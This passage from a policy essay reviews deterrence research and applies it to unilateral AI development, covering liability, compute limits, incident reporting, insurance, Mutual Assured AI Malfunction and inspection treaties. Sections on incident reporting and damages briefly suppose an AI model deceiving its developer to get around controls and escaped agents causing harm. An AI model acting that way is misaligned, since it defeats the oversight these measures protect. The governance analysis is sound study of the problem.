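Researchers who study ordinary crime have many more offences to count and can often find a comparison group. *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013), a review, found that increases in police presence consistently deterred crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences had at most a modest effect. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), a review of the economic research, also found far less evidence that harsher punishment deters crime than that policing does.

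Nagin, in a later book chapter also called *Deterrence*, describes five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing:

- In a randomized trial with people who had not paid court fines, the imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, made many of them pay.
- California imposed 25 years or more for a third serious felony. People with two such convictions had about 20% fewer arrests than similar people whose second trial had ended in conviction for a lesser crime.
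- Richmond, Virginia, sent gun offenders to federal court for much longer sentences, with no apparent effect on homicide.
- Young people in Florida did not noticeably reduce their offending at 18, when the adult courts took over and penalties rose.
- In a national survey, young men who reached the age of adult punishment put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher, but did not clearly commit fewer crimes.

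The evidence on policing is stronger. In a Minneapolis experiment, police roughly doubled patrols at some high-crime locations, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with similar locations. Robbery rose sharply in Denmark after German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in September 1944. Fraud, which is the closer parallel to forging an ethics approval, was less affected, presumably because street patrols had never done much to prevent it.

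Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people, but the severity of the punishment does not. Punishment depends on the successive probabilities that the authorities will catch, prosecute, convict and sentence the offender. Nearly all the evidence concerns the probability of being caught.

This limits what the research can show about unauthorized technological acts, where it is often unclear whether a law applies. Suppose a scientist who plans to announce an experiment puts the chance that an existing crime covers it at 40%, and the chance of conviction if it does at 90%. The overall chance of punishment is 36%. A new statute that plainly covers the act raises that chance to 90% without lengthening any sentence. Becker's model implies that the increase should deter the scientist, but the policing studies did not test the effect of making a law's coverage clearer.

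Research on specific deterrence gives little reason to credit He's good behaviour to his imprisonment. *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* (Petrich, Pratt and colleagues, 2021) combined 116 studies and found that custody had no effect on reoffending, or slightly increased it, compared with sanctions such as probation. According to the College of Policing's *Imprisonment and other custodial sanctions*, the analysis found no conditions under which custody reduced reoffending. The result applies only loosely to He, because a biophysicist with a lifetime ban from fertility clinics has little in common with the typical prisoner in those studies. Still, Morris did not release another worm, although he never went to prison.

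### Does speed matter?

Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, surveyed academics who study crime, and 48% expected the speed of punishment to play a major role in deterrence. The two economists then tested this with speed cameras in a Czech town. An administrative backlog had delayed some of 14,250 tickets by up to three months. The town later processed another 11,250 in random order, so some drivers got theirs within days and others weeks later.

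Receiving a ticket reduced a driver's likelihood of speeding by 34% to 44%, and the effect lasted. Late tickets deterred speeding as much as prompt ones. But delays of four weeks or more reduced the share of fines that drivers paid on time by 7% to 9%, perhaps because drivers took the delay as a sign that the office was bad at collecting.

Sending tickets quickly had another advantage, which Dušek and Traxler call mechanical, because drivers who get a ticket sooner slow down sooner. One person's speeding does limited harm in a few extra weeks, whereas a spreading virus can become permanently established in that time. Authorities dealing with new technology therefore have a good reason to act quickly even if faster punishment doesn't make people fear it more.

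### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can make the behaviour it punishes more common. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. Parents often collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay with the children. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged parents 10 shekels, about $2.70, for being ten or more minutes late. These centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

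| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and stayed high after the fine was removed. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, an economics textbook, suggests that parents had been punctual out of consideration for the staff, and that the fine turned lateness into something they could buy. The fine was also low compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter in Israel earned.

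Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on the information the fine gave parents. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who came late, and they may have feared that a centre would eventually expel their child. From the fine, they learned the worst they could expect. In the model, an owner is either severe and able to expel a child, or mild and able only to charge money, and parents cannot tell which.

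The same reasoning applies to a regulator. Take again a start-up worth $25 million with a licence and nothing without one, and suppose it sees a 50% chance that the regulator would shut out anyone who launches illegally. Its expected loss from an illegal launch is $12.5 million. Then the regulator settles with another company for $900,000 and restores its licences. If the start-up now puts the chance of exclusion at 5%, and otherwise expects the same fine, its expected loss falls to about $2.1 million, so the first penalty in the field has weakened deterrence. No company is known to have drawn this conclusion from Swarm's settlement, but the risk is a good reason for a regulator settling a first case to say publicly that later offenders may face harsher sanctions.

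Later experiments suggest that the day-care result is less general than it seemed. In an online survey that described the day-care situation and a similar one about reporting income for tax, respondents said they would behave better if there was a fine, and returned to their earlier answers once it was removed. Survey answers are weaker evidence than what parents did in Haifa, but that study's ten day-care centres are also a small sample from which to draw a general rule about human behaviour.

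In *Fines vs. Fees*, Teixeira (2024) ran an experiment in which one participant could take money from another. A fee that the taker paid beforehand significantly reduced the amount taken. An equal fine charged afterwards had no significant overall effect. If people misbehave because a payment feels like a purchase, the fee should have deterred less than the fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini thought a very large fine would presumably have kept parents punctual. Their study is a warning about small fines for conduct that people had avoided partly out of decency or uncertainty. Swarm's engineers and Brazil's soy growers had already broken a rule before anyone set a price for doing so, so the warning applies better to people who are still hesitating to break one.

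### What deters companies

Evidence on corporate offences is closer to the cases of Swarm and OpenAI, but weaker. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) summarized 106 studies of laws, punishments, inspections and other measures. New or changed laws had a small deterrent effect on companies. The results for punitive sanctions such as fines and arrests were too mixed to support a conclusion. Combining several measures had a small but consistent effect on both companies and individuals.

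Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, calculated 80 effects from 58 studies. Regulatory policy, such as regular inspections, was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, though that result varied with the type of study. Combined measures again worked best.

Both reviews leave the question largely open. Simpson and colleagues rated the evidence as low quality and noticed that older studies found significant effects more often, possibly because their designs were weaker. 3ie, which grades reviews, has high confidence in the methods of Simpson and colleagues and low confidence in those of Schell-Busey and colleagues. Several of the same researchers later warned in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) that pooling studies is problematic when the field has no agreed definition of corporate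 crime.

The FCC combined a fine on Swarm with a delay to its next licence, years of supervision and a warning to companies that sell launches. The lack of imitators is at least consistent with the reviews, but it shouldn't be credited to the $900,000 fine alone.

### What better evidence would look like

Courts cannot assign prison sentences at random to scientists who create gene-edited babies, so researchers could instead study smaller, more common violations in the same fields, such as late filings or transmissions outside a licensed frequency. A regulator could send warnings or inspectors to a random half of licence holders and compare the two groups' violations a year later. The Czech speeding study shows that an agency can randomize part of its work without neglecting the rest.

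Another method is to count attempts as well as completed acts. If launch brokers, fertility clinics and ethics boards reported their refusals to a confidential register, researchers could see whether improper requests fell after a well-known punishment. The researchers would also have to check that people had not just gone elsewhere.

Comparing places where a law took effect at different times can help show whether it deterred people, but only if the conduct was common enough to count beforehand. This method doesn't work for Florida's geoengineering ban because nobody could identify an earlier release there.

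Deterrence can be tested more rigorously, as research on gang violence shows. Under focused deterrence, police warn particular groups that any serious violence will bring every available penalty. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* reviews 50 controlled evaluations of such programmes, nine of them randomized, and finds that they reduced crime by 23% on average. No comparable body of work exists for unauthorized technological acts. Even a good trial on late filings might reveal little about how to deter a person willing to alter the climate.

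### Features that went with restraint

Dependence on an institution is the feature most clearly associated with stopping. Cline needed grants and Swarm needed licences, and the bodies that issued them could refuse without proving a crime. Nagin's chapter suggests another reason why such people are careful. Someone who is arrested can lose friends, status and work whatever the sentence. A professor has more of these to lose than a man who lives in an RV, and such informal losses may be much larger than the official penalty.

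Dependence on an institution deters people only if the institution depends much less on them. SpaceX needed launch licences, but the government needed SpaceX's rockets, and the company broke the terms of its licence in 2020 without paying a fine. People who work within institutions may also be more cautious to begin with, in which case dependence explains less of their restraint than it appears to.

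Clear rules did not deter everyone. Swarm went ahead despite a written refusal, He Jiankui knew that his project was forbidden, and Strobel continued after learning of the rule. Clear rules did help afterwards, because officials could act without arguing for years about whether the rules applied. They may also have deterred many other people, who therefore don't appear among these cases.

Quick detection helped only when officials could still block a next step. The State Department contacted Wilson within days, but too late to recall his files. The FCC took 54 days to act against Swarm. The company's first satellites could not be recalled, but its next four were still on the ground.

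### Features that went with repetition

Actors could continue more easily when they could move to another country. Make Sunsets left Mexico for Nevada, and Russ George turned to Canada after other countries had blocked his plans. But moving only helps if the new country offers what the actor needs, and a foreign licence would not have given Swarm what it needed.

Acts that could not be undone led other people to repeat them, even when the first actor gave up. Indian officials stopped Navbharat from selling its cotton, but farmers kept planting seed descended from it.

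Public sympathy also mattered, and it may partly reflect how many people were involved. Politicians needed to please Brazil's soy growers, while almost nobody outside He Jiankui's laboratory defended him.

These features overlap too much to separate their effects using the table. Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, and there are only 14 cases. The seeds and the virus were both impossible to recall and popular with farmers, so either feature could account for the legalization.

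### People who would accept the punishment

As Becker's model allows, someone who expects to cure a disease may consider three years in prison well worth it. Raising the sentence to seven years might only add to their sense of sacrifice.

Few people in these cases acted as if they were willing to be punished. He Jiankui forged documents, Cline denied his experiments when an ethicist asked about them, and Morris released his worm from another university's computer. Strobel came closest by calling his experiment civil disobedience, but he also argued that the rule did not cover his bacteria. People who hide an act or dispute the charge evidently care about the penalty, even if they underestimate it.

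A determined leader needs helpers, who are usually less committed. Doctors transferred He Jiankui's embryos without knowing they had been edited, and he might not have found any willing to do it knowingly. The threat of losing a medical licence could deter a doctor even if no penalty would have deterred him.

A lawful route reduces what even a true believer gains by breaking the rule. If a researcher values an experiment at $10 million and has no way to get permission, the expected sanction must exceed $10 million to deter them. If a year-long review has an 80% chance of approving the experiment, and the delay reduces its value by 5%, waiting is worth $0.8 \times 0.95 \times 10 = 7.6$ million dollars, and any expected sanction above $2.4 million makes waiting the better choice. This calculation would have fitted Strobel well, since he skipped his application to save a year.

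The calculation has no effect on someone whose plan no honest reviewer would approve. If that person also needs no helpers and doesn't fear prison, a threat will fail, and the authorities have to physically prevent the act or take away the means to carry it out.

### Secrecy and chilled research

Punishment could also deter people it was not aimed at, or lead others to hide dangerous work. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (2025) distinguishes 13 ways punishment might influence offending, eight of which would increase it. The evidence for many of the 13 is mixed.

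Secrecy can cancel the deterrent effect of a longer sentence. If a researcher faces three years in prison and an 80% chance of discovery, the expected term is 2.4 years. If the maximum rises to seven years but hiding the work cuts the chance of discovery to 30%, the expected term falls to 2.1 years. Secrecy also leaves the public worse off, because doctors cannot monitor children they don't know about.

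But people also hid their work when penalties were mild. Cline lied even though he faced no criminal charge. According to CBS News, the Chinese researcher who concealed a six-year-old's death in a gene-editing trial did so even though the treatment had not needed national approval. Fear of damage to their reputations can be enough to make people hide such work, so lighter sentences would not necessarily lead them to disclose it.

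Authorities can give people a better reason to come forward by punishing concealment separately and reducing the penalty for those who report promptly. This approach has limits. New Zealand offered farmers immunity for information about the rabbit virus, but nobody seems to have named the smuggler.

Harsh rules can also frighten people who have done nothing wrong. Charles Thomas lost access to his Harvard grants for five months over a missing form, and a young scientist who saw this might reasonably have chosen another subject. Nobody can count such decisions, just as nobody can count the violations that punishment prevented.

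The best approach is to draft the offence narrowly. The offence China created in 2021 covers implanting an edited embryo but not laboratory research, whereas Florida's weather-modification ban covers small experiments and ordinary cloud seeding. He Jiankui's imprisonment has not ended open work on embryo editing, which start-ups such as Origin Genomics still publicize.

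## What could deter unilateral action with AI

China could imprison He Jiankui because the state was as powerful after his experiment as before it. Punishment may not be possible after unilateral AI action, in which one developer, group or state builds or uses AI in a way that affects everyone, without the others' consent. Whoever first builds an AI far more capable than any rival's might become too powerful to punish. Even if no one gains that much power, the harm could exceed any penalty a court can impose, or the actor might be unable to pay the penalty.

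### Actors who cannot pay for the harm

An actor is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest. An electric utility worth $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, and spend too little on safety.

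Even a rich company can be judgment-proof. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer can lose no more than its $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion a year. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $2 billion a year on a precaution that would remove the risk, although the precaution would save the public five times its cost.

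The choice of liability rule can narrow this gap. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose a different precaution costs $700 million and halves the risk, and courts regard it as proper care. Under strict liability, the developer skips it because it would save only $500 million in expected payments. Under negligence, the precaution removes all liability, so the developer spends $700 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion. Shavell proves that a negligence rule can lead even a company that couldn't pay for the whole harm to take proper care. But courts have to know what proper care is, and nobody has settled that for advanced AI.

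### When success puts the actor beyond punishment

Shavell's model assumes that somebody will still be able to collect after the accident. Suppose instead that nobody can punish the actor after a success. Let $q$ be the probability that the attempt succeeds, $G$ the gain from success, $S$ the sanction for a failed attempt and $p$ the probability of receiving that sanction after a failure. The threat deters someone indifferent to risk only if

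$$(1-q)\,pS > qG.$$

As an illustration, let the gain be $10 billion, and let a failed attempt lead to punishment 80% of the time.

| Chance of success | Sanction needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 1% | $126 million |
| 10% | $1.4 billion |
| 50% | $12.5 billion |
| 90% | $112.5 billion |
| 99% | $1.24 trillion |

A better chance of success raises the expected gain and makes punishment less likely. When the chance rises from 50% to 90%, the expected gain less than doubles, but the sanction needed to deter the act becomes nine times as large.

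A fixed sanction of $5 billion deters only an actor whose chance of success is below 29%. If punishment after a failure were certain, that limit would rise to 33%. If the actor had just $2 billion and faced only financial penalties, the limit would be about 14%. Deterrence depends on the actor's own estimate of its chance of success, so an overconfident developer is harder to deter than a realistic one.

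*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worth attempting only if victory is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, $D$ the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and $I$ the cost of the attempt. With $D$ at 1,000 and $I$ at 10, victory must be worth more than 9,100 if the strike has a 10% chance of success, but only 122 if it has a 90% chance. Nuclear powers keep $\pi$ low by hiding missiles in submarines. In the paper's model of the AGI race, the winner dominates every field and the loser cannot retaliate, so the threat that stabilizes the nuclear standoff is missing.

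Some scholars doubt that the winner of an AI race would be safe from punishment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear arsenals even against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Other analysts expect spies to erase any lead quickly. If they are right, the chance of escaping punishment is much smaller than the chance of building superintelligence.

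The formula also leaves out what a failure would do to the actor. Developers who expect to die if they lose control of their AI have a reason to hold back even without a law. A legal sanction would add little, because a catastrophe on that scale might leave no court to impose it.

Most offences involving AI leave the offender subject to the courts. For example, a company whose agents break into a few servers can still be fined afterwards, so the threat of an ordinary fine can deter it.

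### Licences and audits

A licensing authority can refuse permission before a developer trains or releases a model. This makes unilateral action less likely to succeed, rather than raising the sanction for it. The threat to Swarm's future licences seems to have influenced the company more than its fine did.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four factors for choosing between lawsuits after an accident and rules beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Rules have the advantage that they still work when a developer might be unable to pay or victims might be unable to identify the model that harmed them. Developers' superior knowledge favours lawsuits, because a regulator that understands a model poorly may approve a dangerous one or block a safe one. Shavell concludes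 that governments should directly regulate activities that pose major hazards to health or the environment.

Shavell (1984) shows in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that combining liability with safety regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. In a 1986 article, Shavell adds that under a licence alone, companies that follow the rules do not pay for the remaining risk, so they may still take on too much dangerous work.

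The United States does not require a licence to train advanced AI. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for federal review of the most advanced models, and the government kept it confidential. In September a group of policy advocates wrote to President Trump asking him to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary as well. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in September 2026, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to dates in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

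- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan points out. A company that broke its promises might still face a consumer-protection claim like California's against OpenAI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord legally binding.

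Audits can find problems before a release, but the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from an accreditation rule, but the question is a good one because an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. A government could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors itself.

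### Limits on computing power

Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips, and only a few companies can make them. A government that controls the chips can stop a dangerous project before it produces a model that could be misused.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe. A proposal by members of its staff, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum, so the ban would be strict even by the standards of 2025.

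The proposal would also ban keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed $5 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, together they would need about four years to perform $10^{24}$ operations, which makes a secret run of that size impractical. But they would reach $10^{22}$ in about two weeks, so a small hidden cluster could carry out some of the runs that would need approval.

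Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run of $10^{22}$ operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes $10^{24}$ today. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea.

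Existing law mostly uses computing power to decide whom to supervise. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than $10^{25}$ operations to train. The Commission can then examine the developer's safety work, but the developer does not need permission to start training.

### Reports from inside a company

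An authority can act before a disaster only if somebody tells it about the danger. California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also bars retaliation against employees who assess such risks and report a serious danger. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

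Prompt reports would help regulators stop a series of small incidents before they led to a large one. But SB 53 defines a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Without physical harm, an incident generally counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare website, which injured nobody, might not qualify.

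A reporting duty also cannot reveal what the company has missed, and OpenAI took 54 days to find that intrusion. Employees may notice a danger sooner, but a law that protects their jobs may not protect their careers at other companies. Legislators could help by offering rewards, as American securities law does by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what the government collects in large cases. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, though, even a 30% share would be small compared with what an AI researcher can earn.

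### Personal liability for executives

The threat of prison can deter an executive whose company couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies for judgment-proof actors, who can't fully pay for the harm they cause, and adds that imprisonment is costly to society.

American law sometimes punishes executives without proof that they intended an offence. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rodents in a food warehouse. The president had the authority to correct the problem and had not done so. Under a similar rule for AI, prosecutors would not have to prove that a person knew what an agent was doing. The president was fined only $250, however, and legislators would be more reluctant to allow a long prison term without proof of intent.

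Executives facing prison might cancel a reckless release, or they might make sure nobody tells them about the risks. A law can discourage such deliberate ignorance by requiring a named person to certify that the company ran specified tests. American chief executives already certify their companies' financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. That duty works partly because accountants broadly agree on what a correct report contains, whereas AI developers have no equally settled standard for a safe model.

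Personal liability is also a weak deterrent for an executive who believes the company is about to win an irreversible lead. It increases $S$ in the formula above but does not change $q$.

### Insurance and damages for near misses

If the law required developers to buy insurance, insurers would have to assess the danger before developers began work. Developers with poor safety practices would pay higher premiums or be unable to get cover.

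Compulsory liability insurance encourages care only if insurers can see how careful a developer is. In Shavell's 1986 model, companies required to insure fully take proper care if the premium depends on their precautions, and no care at all if it doesn't, because the insurer will pay either way. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again finds that the requirement strengthens incentives to take care when premiums depend on precautions and weakens them when they don't. An insurer can check that a building has sprinklers, but would find it much harder to tell whether an AI model will behave differently after release.

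A minimum asset requirement is simpler, since it only involves checking whether a company has enough money, but it can shut out useful firms. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars in losses but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring the owner to have $2 million would exclude someone with less who is willing to pay for the expected harm. For AI, such a rule would also favour the largest developers.

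No insurer could cover a catastrophe that killed millions of people. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. The developer would then pay for the uninsurable risk before a catastrophe that could destroy both it and the courts.

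Suppose that for every 1,000 incidents in which an escaped agent causes $1 million in damage, one escape would cause $1 trillion in harm, for which nobody could collect compensation. The developer should then pay an additional $1 billion for each small incident, so that the additional payments over 1,000 incidents equal the expected harm from the catastrophe.

Courts would have trouble with both the estimate and the amount. There are no records of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the one-in-1,000 probability, and the two sides' experts could disagree by a factor of a hundred. The payment would also be a thousand times the actual loss, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, a condition Weil would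 drop. Legislators could change some of these rules by statute, but they could not remove a constitutional limit.

Developers might also hide near misses if courts awarded very large damages for them. Weil's proposal therefore needs a reporting law with heavy penalties for concealment.

### The penalties available in late 2026

Current laws allow much smaller payments. The table compares the maximum fines with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion.

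| Law | When it applies | Maximum penalty | Share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or about $390 million |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Less than 0.01% |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | About 0.02% for a later violation |

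OpenAI took in $1 million about every 40 minutes in 2025. A prosecutor may be able to count several violations, but California's maximum penalty is far below what a developer could gain by releasing a model early. In the illustration above, where the actor stands to gain $10 billion, the European maximum would deter only someone whose chance of success was below about 3%.

These laws are not designed to stop anyone from seizing an irreversible lead. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report incidents. A modest fine may be enough to make a company file a document. Research on other offences also suggests that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its size.

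The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, which could cost the developer far more than a fine of 3% of revenue. That threat has less effect on a company that keeps its most capable model for internal use.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Licensing can't stop a government that refuses to obey the regulator, so states would have to deter one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes one way to do this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that seemed likely to give that rival control over everyone else.

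Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the only state with superintelligence might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear forces, and that those rivals could not trust its promise to behave well. They describe the quickest route to superintelligence as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. This could produce an unbeatable lead or an AI that nobody controls, so even allies would have reason to object. The project would also be vulnerable, because it would depend on huge data centres that are difficult to bury, companies with poor security and a fragile supply of chips.

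The responses would escalate in stages. A state might begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and then bomb the data centres. The most severe step would be to attack targets unrelated to AI. Early steps would give the rival a chance to stop. Unlike nuclear retaliation, most of these attacks would come before the feared act succeeded, so they would work by denying the rival that success.

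Whether a state could detect the right moment is disputed. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, lists unclear red lines and limited visibility among the differences from nuclear deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the visibility problem is larger than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Satellite images can reveal a missile silo, but not whether a data centre's chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next model.

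Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which is enough time for rivals to notice and respond. They also expect inspections to improve visibility. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this reasoning is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but could get them only by making a credible threat. The only alternative may be to threaten something else, such as unrelated assets, which is much more dangerous.

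The disagreement about red lines is partly about how precise they must be. MIRI argues that a rival could automate its research gradually, without any single step justifying an attack. A model built to program well will also be better at AI research, whatever its developer intended. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where that limit lies. This comparison seems weak, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, while people outside a laboratory may not notice AI gradually taking over the writing of its code.

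Even well-timed sabotage might not deter unilateral action. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. Developers can also restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. One observer of war games reported that the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects but only slowed them down. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, say that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

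The threat of sabotage may not deter a state even if it greatly reduces the project's chance of success. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and success is worth $1 trillion to the state. The state will go ahead as long as it sees more than a 10% chance of success, so it will continue even if it expects sabotage to reduce that chance from 50% to 20%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful, because the state would have to spend money protecting its project, might choose less risky research methods, and would make its intentions clearer if it refused every demand for openness.

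The most serious objection is the risk of war. A state might bomb a data centre because of bad intelligence, and the victim might not accept that the attack was defensive. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that evaluations of it are often inaccurate. Two governments could each believe that they would win, or that they must strike before it was too late.

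Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race itself. They argue that rivals would consider sabotage even if nobody had named the strategy, and that agreed steps and better communication would make it less chaotic. The incentive does exist without MAIM, but a government that expects sabotage has more reason to reinforce its data centres and to hide them, which makes detection harder. MAIM is much more convincing as a way to manage a race that states have failed to prevent than as a reason to feel safe in one.

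### Treaties with inspections

MIRI would move the red line to an earlier point that is easier to observe. Inspectors can count chips more reliably than they can judge how close a laboratory is to recursive self-improvement.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition and make its main decisions. Members would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and place large groups of them under inspection. Inspectors would have physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could check how the chips were used. Existing AI applications could continue.

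Finding forbidden research would be harder. By one estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, few enough for governments to interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. A country that openly broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and eventually more forceful disruption of its project. The treaty still depends on a threat similar to MAIM's, but members would have agreed in advance on what was forbidden and would have better evidence of a violation.

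*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, instead proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips would report their computing directly to the agency as well as to their owners, and the agency could lower the legal limit on computing as algorithms improved. MIRI's plan gives more of the checking to the American and Chinese governments, because neither is likely to trust an outside body with its security. A central agency would treat smaller countries more equally, but the American and Chinese governments might not believe its findings.

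Countries outside the agreement could try to build superintelligence, but MIRI argues that a coalition could hold them back if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Secret projects inside member countries are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues admit that a determined government might make substantial progress before the others could intervene, since the agreement leaves existing chips in place. Destroying the chips would give more warning, but it would also end many uses of AI that the agreement is meant to protect.

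Critics also fear that the tracking of chips and researchers would strengthen authoritarian governments. The proposal acknowledges that governments could abuse these powers and suggests limits on them, but it treats control of superintelligence by a few people as the greater danger. That comparison depends on how soon superintelligence would otherwise arrive, and a government might keep the surveillance powers even if superintelligence never arrived.

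For now, politics is the larger obstacle. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so each country has little reason to stop without the other. In the July 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still concede that the political will does not exist, and they suggest starting with less demanding measures, such as greater openness between governments.

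### Published model weights

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, just as Cody Wilson could not recall his gun files. People who have a copy can also retrain the model to remove the developer's safeguards.

Uploading a model's weights is almost certain to succeed, but courts can still punish a company that publishes them under its own name, so a large penalty could deter such a company. The same penalty would not deter a thief who posted stolen weights anonymously, or a small developer with no assets. Good security is the main protection against the thief, and restraining the small developer may require a rule that applies before release.

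Control over chips helps while a model needs a large data centre to run, but not if the model can run on a private computer. If a published model were dangerous enough, governments would have to restrict how people used AI as well as how they trained it, and Scher and colleagues expect such controls to be more invasive. Sabotaging the developer's data centre would not remove copies of the published model.

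Supporters of open release point out that outside researchers can examine published weights, and that sharing them stops one company or state from monopolizing the technology. This is a strong argument for most models, and openness would also make it less likely that one actor becomes too powerful to punish. The argument is weaker for a model that could help a small group cause mass casualties, because one malicious user would be enough. A developer could first give outsiders controlled access for testing, then publish the weights months later if they found no serious danger. This would delay release, but the developer could still correct a mistake during the test.

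### What acts before the deed

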